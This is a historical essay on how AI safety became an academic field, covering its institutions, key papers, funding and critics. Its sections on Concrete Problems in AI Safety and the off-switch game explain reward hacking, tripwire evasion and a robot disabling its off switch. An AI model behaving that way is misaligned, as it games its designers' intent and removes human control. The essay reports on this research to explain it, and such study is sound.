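The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Rees was a former president of the Royal Society, so his support carried weight with scientists who had never heard of Bostrom. He had been dismissive of Vinge and Kurzweil, and his support also shows that an academic could reject the more excited talk about a singularity and still want researchers to study how technology might end civilisation.

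The centre was not fully independent of the earlier circle. Tallinn was already one of the main funders of AI safety work, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the centre's first executive director, was an administrator at the Oxford institute. Sandberg describes the two institutions as siblings. The Leverhulme Trust's £10 million grant for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence was a better sign of wider acceptance, because the charity funds research in every discipline. The new centre opened in 2016, led by Cambridge with Oxford as a partner.

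### Why Oxford closed the institute

By the late 2010s, the Future of Humanity Institute had around 40 staff and more money than it could spend. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. But in 2020 the faculty stopped it from hiring and raising funds. Its AI governance team left the university the next year to escape the restrictions. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the university closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

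In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. The university said only that it regularly reviews how best to organise its research and that it recognised the institute's important contribution to an emerging field. Bostrom told Ough that the reason Oxford gave him was that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. The university suspended him while it investigated, then concluded in August that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. He says Oxford told him that the email played no part in the closure. The hiring freeze had begun more than two years before the email came out, so the email can't have been the original cause.

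The institute and the university had been at odds for years. The institute's staff complained that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into their account after the funder and the university had approved it. But Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and Sandberg admits that it put too little effort into university politics. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom's management.

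The faculty and the institute also disagreed about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The institute employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers, did no required teaching, and relied on two- or three-year contracts, about 30% of which it extended. It had used Oxford's name to publish on its subject in journals and with a university press, but it had few permanent posts and few allies in the faculty that housed it. Oxford did not give up on the subject, and within four months it announced a new laboratory in the same faculty for "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing, with an entirely different staff.

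## Why did AI researchers begin working on the problem between 2013 and 2017?

The AAAI panel that Bart Selman co-chaired in 2009 thought that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. At a meeting in Puerto Rico on 4 January 2015, Selman said that "a good fraction" of AI researchers now felt differently, because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

The main reason Selman gave was that machine perception had started to work, after more than 50 years of trying. Researchers already had programs that could reason, search and plan, but they had assumed that something else would "somehow" supply these programs with information about their surroundings. Even Thrun's driverless car Stanley drove "blind" in 2005, as Selman put it. Once a neural network could recognise what a camera was looking at, engineers could feed the result into the older methods. Robots were starting to recognise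 from video what a person was doing, anticipate what they would do next, and plan hundreds of actions to help.

The core ideas behind these networks dated from the mid-1980s but had needed far more data and computing power. Selman admitted that the field had not expected this, and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. The panel had been calm mainly because AI was progressing slowly. Anyone who had accepted that reason now had grounds to reconsider, even without a new argument about superintelligence.

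Selman gave one scientist's impression, without figures, but he had helped write the 2009 report, so he was in a good position to compare. He didn't claim that human-level AI was close. Programs still lacked common sense, which he illustrated with a sentence about a large ball that crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". A person knows at once that the table was made of Styrofoam, but programs of the time had trouble working this out.

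Researchers also disagreed about what to do. The biologists of 1975 could contain the experiments that might infect people in the laboratory. Selman thought AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones but could hardly restrict the face recognition inside them, which already existed. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate program to monitor them.

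Horvitz, the panel's other chair, had also kept the subject under discussion. Early in 2014 he proposed to Stanford a hundred-year study of AI's effects, and loss of control was one of the 18 topics in his outline. He still expected that delays in deploying useful AI, in hospitals for example, would matter more than the dangers people had raised. He thought research might calm people's fears by showing that the outcomes they dreaded were infeasible.

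### Stuart Russell speaks out

Russell had raised the question "What if we do succeed?" in his 1995 textbook, and in August 2013 he chaired a panel with nearly the same title at IJCAI, a leading AI conference, in Beijing. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher on the panel, wrote in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013) that the hall was completely full. Several panellists had expected the audience to go sightseeing, since the panel took place on a Friday afternoon after the last of the ordinary talks.

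The panellists disagreed about whether humanity ever faces threats to its existence. One said that catastrophes destroy only some groups of people, and Bryson answered, "Groups are getting bigger." Russell wanted AI researchers to organise themselves as scientists had over biological weapons, and to do better than physicists had over nuclear weapons. Thrun was extremely optimistic. The hall was full, so AI researchers were curious about the question, but they may not have shared Russell's concern.

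In April 2014, a few months before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, Russell co-wrote an article for the general public with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. They warned that the long-term impact of AI would depend on whether anyone could control it.

He answered the usual objections in his Puerto Rico talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*. He argued that a machine could be dangerous without malice or an army of robots if it was very good at achieving something other than what people wanted. An internet connection would give it enough influence, since humans also affect the world mostly with words. If designers leave out of the machine's goal something that people value, the best plan for reaching that goal will often push the missing thing to an extreme. For example, a machine told to minimise a building's heating bill, with no mention of comfort,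 would switch the heating off in January.

Russell reminded people who thought superintelligence would never happen that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about what is possible. It is weaker evidence about AI, because people rarely tell stories about experts who correctly called something impossible.

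Russell's most effective comparison was with fusion power. Fusion physicists regard containing the reaction as part of their job, and he thought AI researchers should regard control as part of theirs. One of his slides reads, "It isn't 'Ethics of AI', it's common sense!" In Beijing he had also resisted when Bryson wanted to call the topic AI ethics.

Russell's support made the concern much harder to dismiss in public. The warnings now came from a Berkeley professor who had written more than 200 papers and the field's standard textbook, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015).

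Russell's reputation counted for less among neural network researchers. Some of them dismissed him as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", a nickname for AI based on logic and hand-written rules. This was unfair, because he had worked on machine learning for decades. But deep-learning researchers had just succeeded with methods that much of the field had abandoned, so they had little reason to trust the older generation's judgement about where AI was heading. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known figures in deep learning, all played down the danger at the time. Bengio soon came to think it was a valid concern that a few people should study, but he considered other problems more pressing.

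### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark, Tallinn and others had founded in 2014, held its first conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The programme covered economics, law, the prospects for human-level AI and the intelligence explosion (Future of Life Institute, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). The organisers invited no journalists and forbade anyone to share a speaker's remarks without permission, so that researchers could discuss superintelligence without the press reporting what they said.

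Unlike the AAAI panel, the conference included people from the early circle. Yudkowsky and Vinge joined a panel discussion with Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, after talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk. Tom Mitchell and Tom Dietterich, both members of the 2009 panel, also attended. Horvitz, Selman, Norvig, Russell and all three founders of DeepMind served on the scientific organising committee, so mainstream researchers could attend without embarrassment.

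Progress in AI gave leading researchers a reason to attend the conference, where they took up the early circle's subject. That circle also played a large part in bringing them together. Tallinn, who had long funded the Singularity Institute, helped pay for the conference, and the Cambridge centre he had co-founded also supported it.

### What the open letter said

Participants also helped draft a research agenda, and an open letter summarised the case for it. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Etzioni were among the first to sign. AAAI's magazine printed the letter that winter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by which time it had nearly 7,000 signatures.

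The letter was easy to sign. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and summed this up as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It mentioned "potential pitfalls", but not superintelligence or human extinction. Tegmark wanted common ground between people who feared an existential risk and people like Etzioni, who thought the press was giving AI a bad name. A signature therefore shows little more than that a researcher approved of work on making AI reliable.

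Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) wrote the agenda, which has the same title as the letter. They connected the two groups' concerns by asking the same four questions about the near future and then about the distant one:

| Question | Near-term problem | Long-term problem |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: did I build the system right? | Proving that a self-driving car's software meets its specification | Proving that a machine will still meet it after rewriting itself many times |
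| Validity: did I build the right system? | A vacuum robot that dumps its dirt and cleans it up again | Giving a powerful machine values that nobody can write down in full |
| Security: can anyone tamper with it? | Keeping hackers out | Keeping a dangerous system inside a secure "container" |
| Control: if I built it wrong, can I fix it? | Passing control smoothly from an automated car to its driver | Designing a machine that lets people switch it off |

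The difference between verification and validity explains why proofs alone can't make AI safe. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, the system's behaviour satisfies ψ". For example, φ might state that the road is dry and ψ that the car always stops in time. The proof doesn't apply on a wet road, where φ is false. It also doesn't help if ψ is the wrong requirement, as when a designer asks a cleaning robot to collect as much dirt as possible rather than to keep the floor clean. Nobody can prove that ψ captures what people want, because what people want has no formal definition.

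The long-term half of the agenda drew heavily on the early circle's work. It cited Omohundro and Bostrom on why a machine might resist changes, several of MIRI's technical reports, and the paper on corrigibility. It discussed the intelligence explosion last and quoted the AAAI panel's "overall skepticism" about it. Russell and colleagues made a case for long-term research that did not depend on an intelligence explosion. They argued that any non-negligible chance of building machines that outperform people at most cognitive tasks justified a modest investment, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire.

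This arrangement made near-term and long-term safety look like one subject. It had a good technical basis, since the vacuum robot and the paperclip maximiser have the same fault. It also meant that someone verifying self-driving car software could now count as working on the same agenda as MIRI without changing their work. Musk paid for a round of grants on these topics, and about 300 research groups had applied by the end of March, according to Quanta Magazine.

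### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Researchers who agreed with the letter might still not know what to work on. In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of problems that were ready for experiments. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, one of the leading deep-learning laboratories, and John Schulman worked at OpenAI, a new one. Jacob Steinhardt, at Stanford, and Paul Christiano, at Berkeley, had both attended the San Juan conference. Deep-learning researchers could not dismiss these six as people who worked on an earlier kind of AI.

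"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was about accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Amodei and colleagues distanced their work from Bostrom's because they thought that extreme scenarios about superintelligence could lead to needlessly speculative discussions. They described MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute as part of a "futurist community". The paper illustrated its five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

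**Negative side effects.** The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. Its designers could penalise it for breaking vases, but they couldn't list everything else it might damage. They might instead penalise every change to the room:

reward = reward for the task − λ × *d*(*s*ₜ, *s*₀)

Here *d* measures the difference between the room's current state *s*ₜ and its initial state *s*₀, and λ sets the size of the penalty. But a robot with this reward would also try to stop everyone else from changing the room. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This also fails in some cases. For example, a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box will drop it.

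Reward hacking is when a system earns its reward without doing what its designers intended. A cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess can close its eyes. If its designers notice that a good cleaner uses a lot of bleach and reward it for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Something similar had already happened when researchers used a program that imitates evolution to design a circuit that could keep time. The program produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. One proposed defence was a tripwire, a deliberate weakness that a well-behaved system would leave alone. Amodei and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable system might recognise and avoid the tripwire while misbehaving elsewhere.

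**Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone for its owner. People could judge its work accurately if they spent hours inspecting the office, but they can't do that after every attempt. The robot therefore has to learn from a few careful inspections and many signals that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. One suggestion was to train a second model to predict people's judgements. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, with about 900 human comparisons of its attempts.

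**Safe exploration.** A robot that learns by trial and error needs to try different ways of mopping, but it must not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.

**Distributional shift.** A cleaning robot trained in a factory might use products that are too harsh for an office, or wash the office dog with soap. Machine-learning systems often assign high confidence to such mistakes. For instance, a speech recogniser trained on clear recordings will make errors in a noisy room without flagging them.

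Few of the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" were new. Weld and Etzioni had written about side effects in 1994, Russell and Norvig's vacuum robot was a case of reward hacking, and Yudkowsky's story about tanks and cloudy days was a case of distributional shift. "Concrete Problems" added a set of experiments that a doctoral student could start on. To study side effects, for example, a student could build a simulated room full of vases, ask a program to move a block across it, and rearrange the vases every time to see whether the program had learned to be careful in general.

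Researchers could find the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" interesting without believing in superintelligence, which helped the subject spread. Machine-learning researchers had already been studying safe exploration and distributional shift for years, as the paper's review of earlier work shows. They could now call that work AI safety, which makes the field's later growth harder to interpret.

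### Learning what people want

Russell's group at Berkeley started from the problem of giving a machine the right goal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns how to behave from the rewards it receives. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had helped to develop in the late 1990s, the program observes someone's behaviour and infers what that person finds rewarding. He gave Quanta Magazine the example of a household robot that sees its owner get out of bed, make coffee and then look happy. The robot should conclude that people value coffee in the morning.

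*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that this method has two flaws. First, the robot could learn to want coffee itself, when it should learn to make coffee for its owner. Second, the robot learns less from watching a person make coffee as efficiently as possible than from a person who slows down, explains the steps and shows it where to find more beans.

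Their solution was to treat the situation as a game in which the human and the robot are on the same side. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what is rewarding. This gives the robot a reason to learn from the human and the human a reason to teach it, although nobody programmed in either behavior.

They illustrated this with a person who makes office supplies. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. The robot knows that the two values add up to 1 but not what each value is. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

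| She makes | Worth to her | The robot infers | The robot makes | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | She prefers staples, perhaps strongly | 90 staples | 45.90 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | She values both about equally | 50 of each | 50.00 |

If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples. She gives up 0.02 by making one of each instead, but gains 4.10 because the robot gets a better idea of what she wants. Real tasks are much harder, since computing the best strategies for both players quickly becomes very demanding. The model also assumes that the human knows her own values. Russell had acknowledged in Puerto Rico that people are inconsistent and weak-willed, and disagree with one another.

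### When a robot should keep its off switch

The same group then applied the idea to the off switch in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). MIRI's researchers had tried to make a machine indifferent to whether anyone pressed its off switch. This group instead looked for conditions that would give the machine an incentive to keep the switch working. They found that it has to be uncertain about what people want and treat a person's pressing the switch as evidence about that.

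Imagine a robot that is about to throw out a pile of old papers. Doing so is worth 10 to its owner if the papers are rubbish and −10 if they are important. The robot thinks there is a 60% chance that they are rubbish. It has three options:

- Disable the off switch and throw the papers out. This is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Announce its plan and wait. An owner who knows what the papers are will let it continue if they are rubbish and switch it off if they aren't, so this is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

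The robot does best to wait because waiting serves its owner, so it needs no special rule about off switches. Waiting would have no such advantage if the robot were equally likely to be turned off by lightning instead of by the owner, because a lightning strike would not reflect any knowledge of the papers.

The result depends on how sure the robot is and how reliable the owner is. Here are the same sums for different levels of confidence, first with an owner who never makes a mistake and then with one who makes the wrong choice 5% of the time:

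| Robot's confidence that the papers are rubbish | Act at once | Wait for a perfect owner | Wait for an owner who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

The robot never gains by disabling the switch when its owner is perfect, but with the fallible owner it disables the switch in the last two rows. In this example, the robot defers only if its owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. We would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

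A robot can be confident and wrong. If a design fault makes it 99% sure, it will ignore its owner in exactly the situation the off switch is meant for. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also noted that their robot has no way to learn what its owner wants except through the off switch. With another way to learn, it might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise found that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences.

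The Berkeley group had turned an argument about whether machines would resist their owners into a calculation, though it had not solved the problem of control. Other researchers could change the assumptions and see how the result changed.

### The Berkeley centre and the first workshops

Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley in 2016. Surf Wiki lists seven co-investigators, including Selman, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan. They were already established in robotics, game theory, cognitive science and other parts of AI, and none had built their careers at MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute. Their doctoral students could work on alignment under supervisors whom any computer science department would recognise.

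Open Philanthropy provided much of the centre's early money, so the centre did not grow entirely out of the usual academic funding. "The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, as well as a career award and a student fellowship from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). These awards support a researcher's work in general, so they don't show that NSF reviewers had approved this topic. Russell had proposed the central idea, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in his Puerto Rico slides before the centre was founded.

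In 2016 NeurIPS accepted the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and in 2017 IJCAI accepted the one on the off switch. Both were full conference papers, whereas MIRI's "Corrigibility" had been a workshop paper. The main machine-learning conferences also began hosting workshops in the area. ICML and NeurIPS each held one called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" in 2016, with Steinhardt among the organisers. That title would not have put off researchers who disliked talk of superintelligence. By 2017 NeurIPS had a workshop called "Aligned Artificial Intelligence".

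### The sceptics

Most AI researchers still had other priorities. Andrew Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars made the serious point that nobody could do useful work on a problem so far in the future. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* answered part of this objection by describing useful work that people could do immediately. Russell replied to the rest in *Human Compatible*, where he wrote that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived. This comparison is fairer to what AI companies were trying to do, but it doesn't settle how soon they would succeed, which was Ng's main disagreement with him.

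Other critics thought the concern distracted people from harm AI was already doing. In June 2016 the researcher Kate Crawford argued in The New York Times that the people speaking most loudly about superintelligence were affluent white men, while biased software was harming people who faced discrimination.

In 2016, Etzioni tried to settle what the experts believed by asking AAAI's fellows, a group of distinguished AI researchers, when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Eighty of the 193 fellows replied. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never happen. Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that for 92.5% of respondents, superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. He published the results in MIT Technology Review under a headline that said the experts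 did not think superintelligence was a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Someone who expects it in 40 years may still be very worried about it. Russell, himself a fellow, had answered "more than 25 years".

Dafoe and Russell preferred the survey by Müller and Bostrom, which had asked about the consequences of human-level AI. More than half of its respondents gave at least a 15% chance that these would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Etzioni had already objected that many of the respondents came from conferences on the philosophy of AI and on artificial general intelligence, where interest in human-level AI was unusually strong. His own sample was better for judging mainstream opinion, and its answers are good evidence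 that few leading researchers expected superintelligence soon. But he had not asked them whether superintelligence would threaten humanity, which was the subject of his headline.

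## What did money and organised recruitment do?

When AI researchers met in Puerto Rico in January 2015, hardly anyone earned a living from AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Thiel and Tallinn had paid for much of the early work themselves. In 2025, one foundation gave the field about $400 million.

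### The first large grants

Elon Musk's gift of $10 million to the Future of Life Institute became public on 15 January 2015, ten days after the conference ended. He presented himself as following the experts, saying in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," and adding that he agreed with them. Those researchers had just come from the conference, which Tallinn had helped pay for, so Tallinn's smaller donation helped bring about Musk's.

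Most of Musk's money was for technical research, and the rest for economics, law, ethics and policy, according to CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre that he advised. The institute planned to spend about $6 million in the first round. Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell and the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, added $1,186,000. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, reported almost 300 proposals and 37 winning teams.

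The large number of proposals submitted within a few months shows that many researchers were willing to work on the subject, though some could apply with work they were already doing.

### What a grant buys

The 37 teams shared about $7 million over three years, an average of roughly $63,000 per team per year, which is close to the cost of one doctoral student.

Funding even one student can help a field grow. In American computer science departments, a supervisor's grants usually pay a student's stipend and tuition, so a student can rarely spend five years on a question that nobody will fund. With a grant, the student can publish on it, become a professor and take on students in turn, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell did. Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute helped to fund his work at Berkeley on whether an AI system would let people switch it off, and he now runs an alignment group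 at MIT. Grants also pay for workshops, where researchers find co-authors, and for short-term posts that keep new graduates in the field when industry would pay them more.

A single grant can now be far larger than the whole 2015 round. In September 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $28.7 million over three years for FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*. The money was for more technical staff, a governance team, and a programme of internships and fellowships.

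### One dominant funder

Open Philanthropy followed the subject for several years before it gave any money. Its staff wanted to know why mainstream computer scientists had not engaged with the arguments. They paused their enquiries when they heard about the Puerto Rico conference, and then attended it. They also looked for experts who could explain why the risk was not worth preparing for, and found the objections largely unconvincing.

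The open letter also influenced them, through an odd argument that GiveWell set out in August 2015. If the signatories really thought that loss of control deserved research, that was a reason to take it seriously. If they had signed without thinking so, the experts weren't paying attention, which was a reason for somebody else to prepare. The letter counted in favour of funding either way, so it did little to test whether funding was justified.

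The same overview lists Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt as scientific advisers to Open Philanthropy. Less than a year later, they and four co-authors published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper was therefore less independent of the field's donors than its authors' affiliations suggest, though advising a funder doesn't make anyone's work less sound.

From 2017 to 2024 Open Philanthropy gave about $336 million to AI safety, some 12% of all its giving, by an analysis that Longterm Wiki quotes. It changed its name in November 2025, as Coefficient Giving (2025) told its subscribers. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, gives rough figures for the main private donors:

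| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Tallinn) | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |

Many of these figures are best guesses from public information, and some money may be counted twice because the larger funders give to the smaller ones. Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2025 includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* puts the funder's AI safety spending in 2024 at about $50 million, but part of the apparent eightfold jump from 2024 to 2025 probably comes from differences in how the spending was counted.

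Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three-quarters of the bulletin's total for 2025, and most of that year's private money even with a generous allowance for error. Researchers it turns down have few comparable funders to apply to. The OpenAI Foundation is expected to become a funder in 2026, which raises another difficulty because it owns a large stake in OpenAI, whose products safety researchers examine. Tallinn's fund has its own priorities, including speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches.

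### Public money

Ordinary science funders came later and spent less. The US National Science Foundation opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, who studies the AI safety community, said in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that the programme had about $20 million. Proposals had to pass the foundation's own review, which makes the programme better evidence of academic acceptance than a private gift. That evidence is weaker because the foundation ran the programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy.

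In 2023 the British government put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the body now called the AI Security Institute. *AI safety on whose terms?*, an article published in *Science* the same year, argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that research also had to cover the social setting in which people build and use AI.

### Fellowships and courses

A fellowship can give a programmer or a physics graduate a start in safety research within months, whereas a doctorate takes about five years. The best-known fellowship, MATS, began in 2021 and pairs each participant with an established researcher who supervises a project. Applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

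According to Longterm Wiki, MATS takes more than 100 people a year, and 78% of its alumni work on alignment. The 78% probably overstates the programme's effect, because people apply to MATS wanting to do this work, and some would have found another way into the field. A fairer test would compare applicants who just got a place with those who just missed one.

Other programmes take people at earlier or later stages. BlueDot Impact began as a training organisation in 2022. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator teaches the engineering skills needed for technical posts, and received £845,790 from Open Philanthropy in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. Anthropic pays its fellows $2,100 a week, and more than 40% of them go on to full-time jobs, so the programme also serves as a recruitment channel for the company.

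Donors can fund more places on such programmes much more easily than they can increase the number of people who apply. Good stipends must attract some applicants, but a twentyfold rise in applications suggests that interest was also growing for other reasons.

### Counting the people

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2022 that the field had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers, 300 in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy. His 2025 estimate was about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work.

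He made the later estimate by finding organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then judging from their websites how many people worked on safety. This counts staff at AI safety organisations, so it misses people who do safety research elsewhere, such as a professor who spends half the week on alignment and calls it language-model research. It also omits many Chinese groups. A researcher at Russell's Berkeley centre told McAleese that it had about 18 technical staff, while the list gave 10.

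Other errors inflate the count. A member of Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people McAleese counted there worked on advanced AI. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The total is probably still too low, because the method leaves out whole university departments.

The growth rate is less certain than the total. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for about three-fifths of the 500 non-technical staff in the new count. They may have been smaller then, but they probably employed more than 100 people between them, so some of the fivefold growth must come from a more complete list of organisations. The figures for technical staff look more reliable. McAleese found that their number had grown by about 21% a year since 2010, slowly at first and much faster after 2020.

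Government bodies in Britain, the European Union and the United States employ about one in eight of the people on his lists. The British institute has 75, more than any other organisation he counted.

### An "epistemic community"

Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying the people behind these organisations in 2022. They started with the recipients of grants from the short-lived FTX Future Fund, then looked more widely at who did AI safety research and how they had entered the field. Ahmed recalled that many had studied computer science, mathematics, statistics, physics or philosophy. They had read the same few books, among them Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, and often the same blogs.

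The result, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, appeared in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. It describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and examines four places where the group maintains itself:

- **Forums and career advice.** An undergraduate worried about AI can join a student group, read *Superintelligence*, get advice on a forum and choose a job on the strength of it.
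- **Forecasting.** Members estimate when human-level AI will arrive and how likely disaster is.
- **Research papers.** Much of the work goes straight onto web forums without peer review, so others can build on it within days.
- **Prize competitions.** Donors offer money for answers to questions that they have chosen.

These practices support each other. Forecasts that human-level AI is near make the research seem urgent, which gives people a reason to skip peer review. The forums where they post their work also bring in recruits. Members then take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and bring the ideas with them. Ahmed also pointed to think tanks and polling organisations within the network, which supply journalists and politicians with statistics about the risk.

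Ahmed and her colleagues started with grantees of the Future Fund, an effective altruist donor, so they were bound to find a close-knit group with ties to effective altruism. Their method could not show how many safety researchers had no such ties. But they set out to describe this one community in detail, and their account is convincing as a description of the people whom organised funding reached.

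Ahmed later told a Stanford workshop that shared ideology had helped the community build its field and spread information. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety* calls the community's success "enviably effective" but warns that such uniformity excludes outsiders. Hadfield-Menell gave the workshop a technical version of the warning. A machine may sacrifice whatever its designers leave out of its goal, so designers who all care about the same things put what other people care about at risk, perhaps without noticing.

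Kevin Frazier (2024) countered in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that the community draws on many disciplines and that critics can't easily dismiss it as insular. However, people from different disciplines can still hold a narrow range of opinions if they have all read the same books.

The best figures on separation concern AI safety and AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped co-authorship on 6,442 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Researchers in any two specialisms mostly work with others in their own, and the separation here is real but less extreme than 80% suggests. If researchers chose co-authors at random, 50% of collaborations would stay within a group if the two groups were equally large, and 68% would if one were four times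 the size of the other.

### The charge of eugenic roots

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on biased AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, made a much stronger accusation in the same journal. They grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism, which is closely related to Extropianism, looks forward to settling space and creating new kinds of minds. Longtermism holds that our effects on the distant future are among the most important concerns in ethics.

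Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, including its view of intelligence as a quantity for ranking people, and that these ideas motivate the race to build artificial general intelligence. On its project page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's institute, DAIR, says that the movement harms marginalised groups and concentrates power while using the language of "safety" to evade accountability. The criticism therefore applies to both the companies building advanced AI and the people warning against it.

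It is undisputed that Bostrom and Yudkowsky met on the Extropians mailing list and that *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos for intelligence. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), other critics in AI ethics have attributed the interest in extinction to class, arguing that elites worry about it because it is the only harm from AI likely to reach them.

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, granted that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cost lives, yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else. Brennan compared them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree but both believe in elections and free speech. It is a mistake, though, to assume that anyone who holds one of the beliefs the label covers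 holds them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

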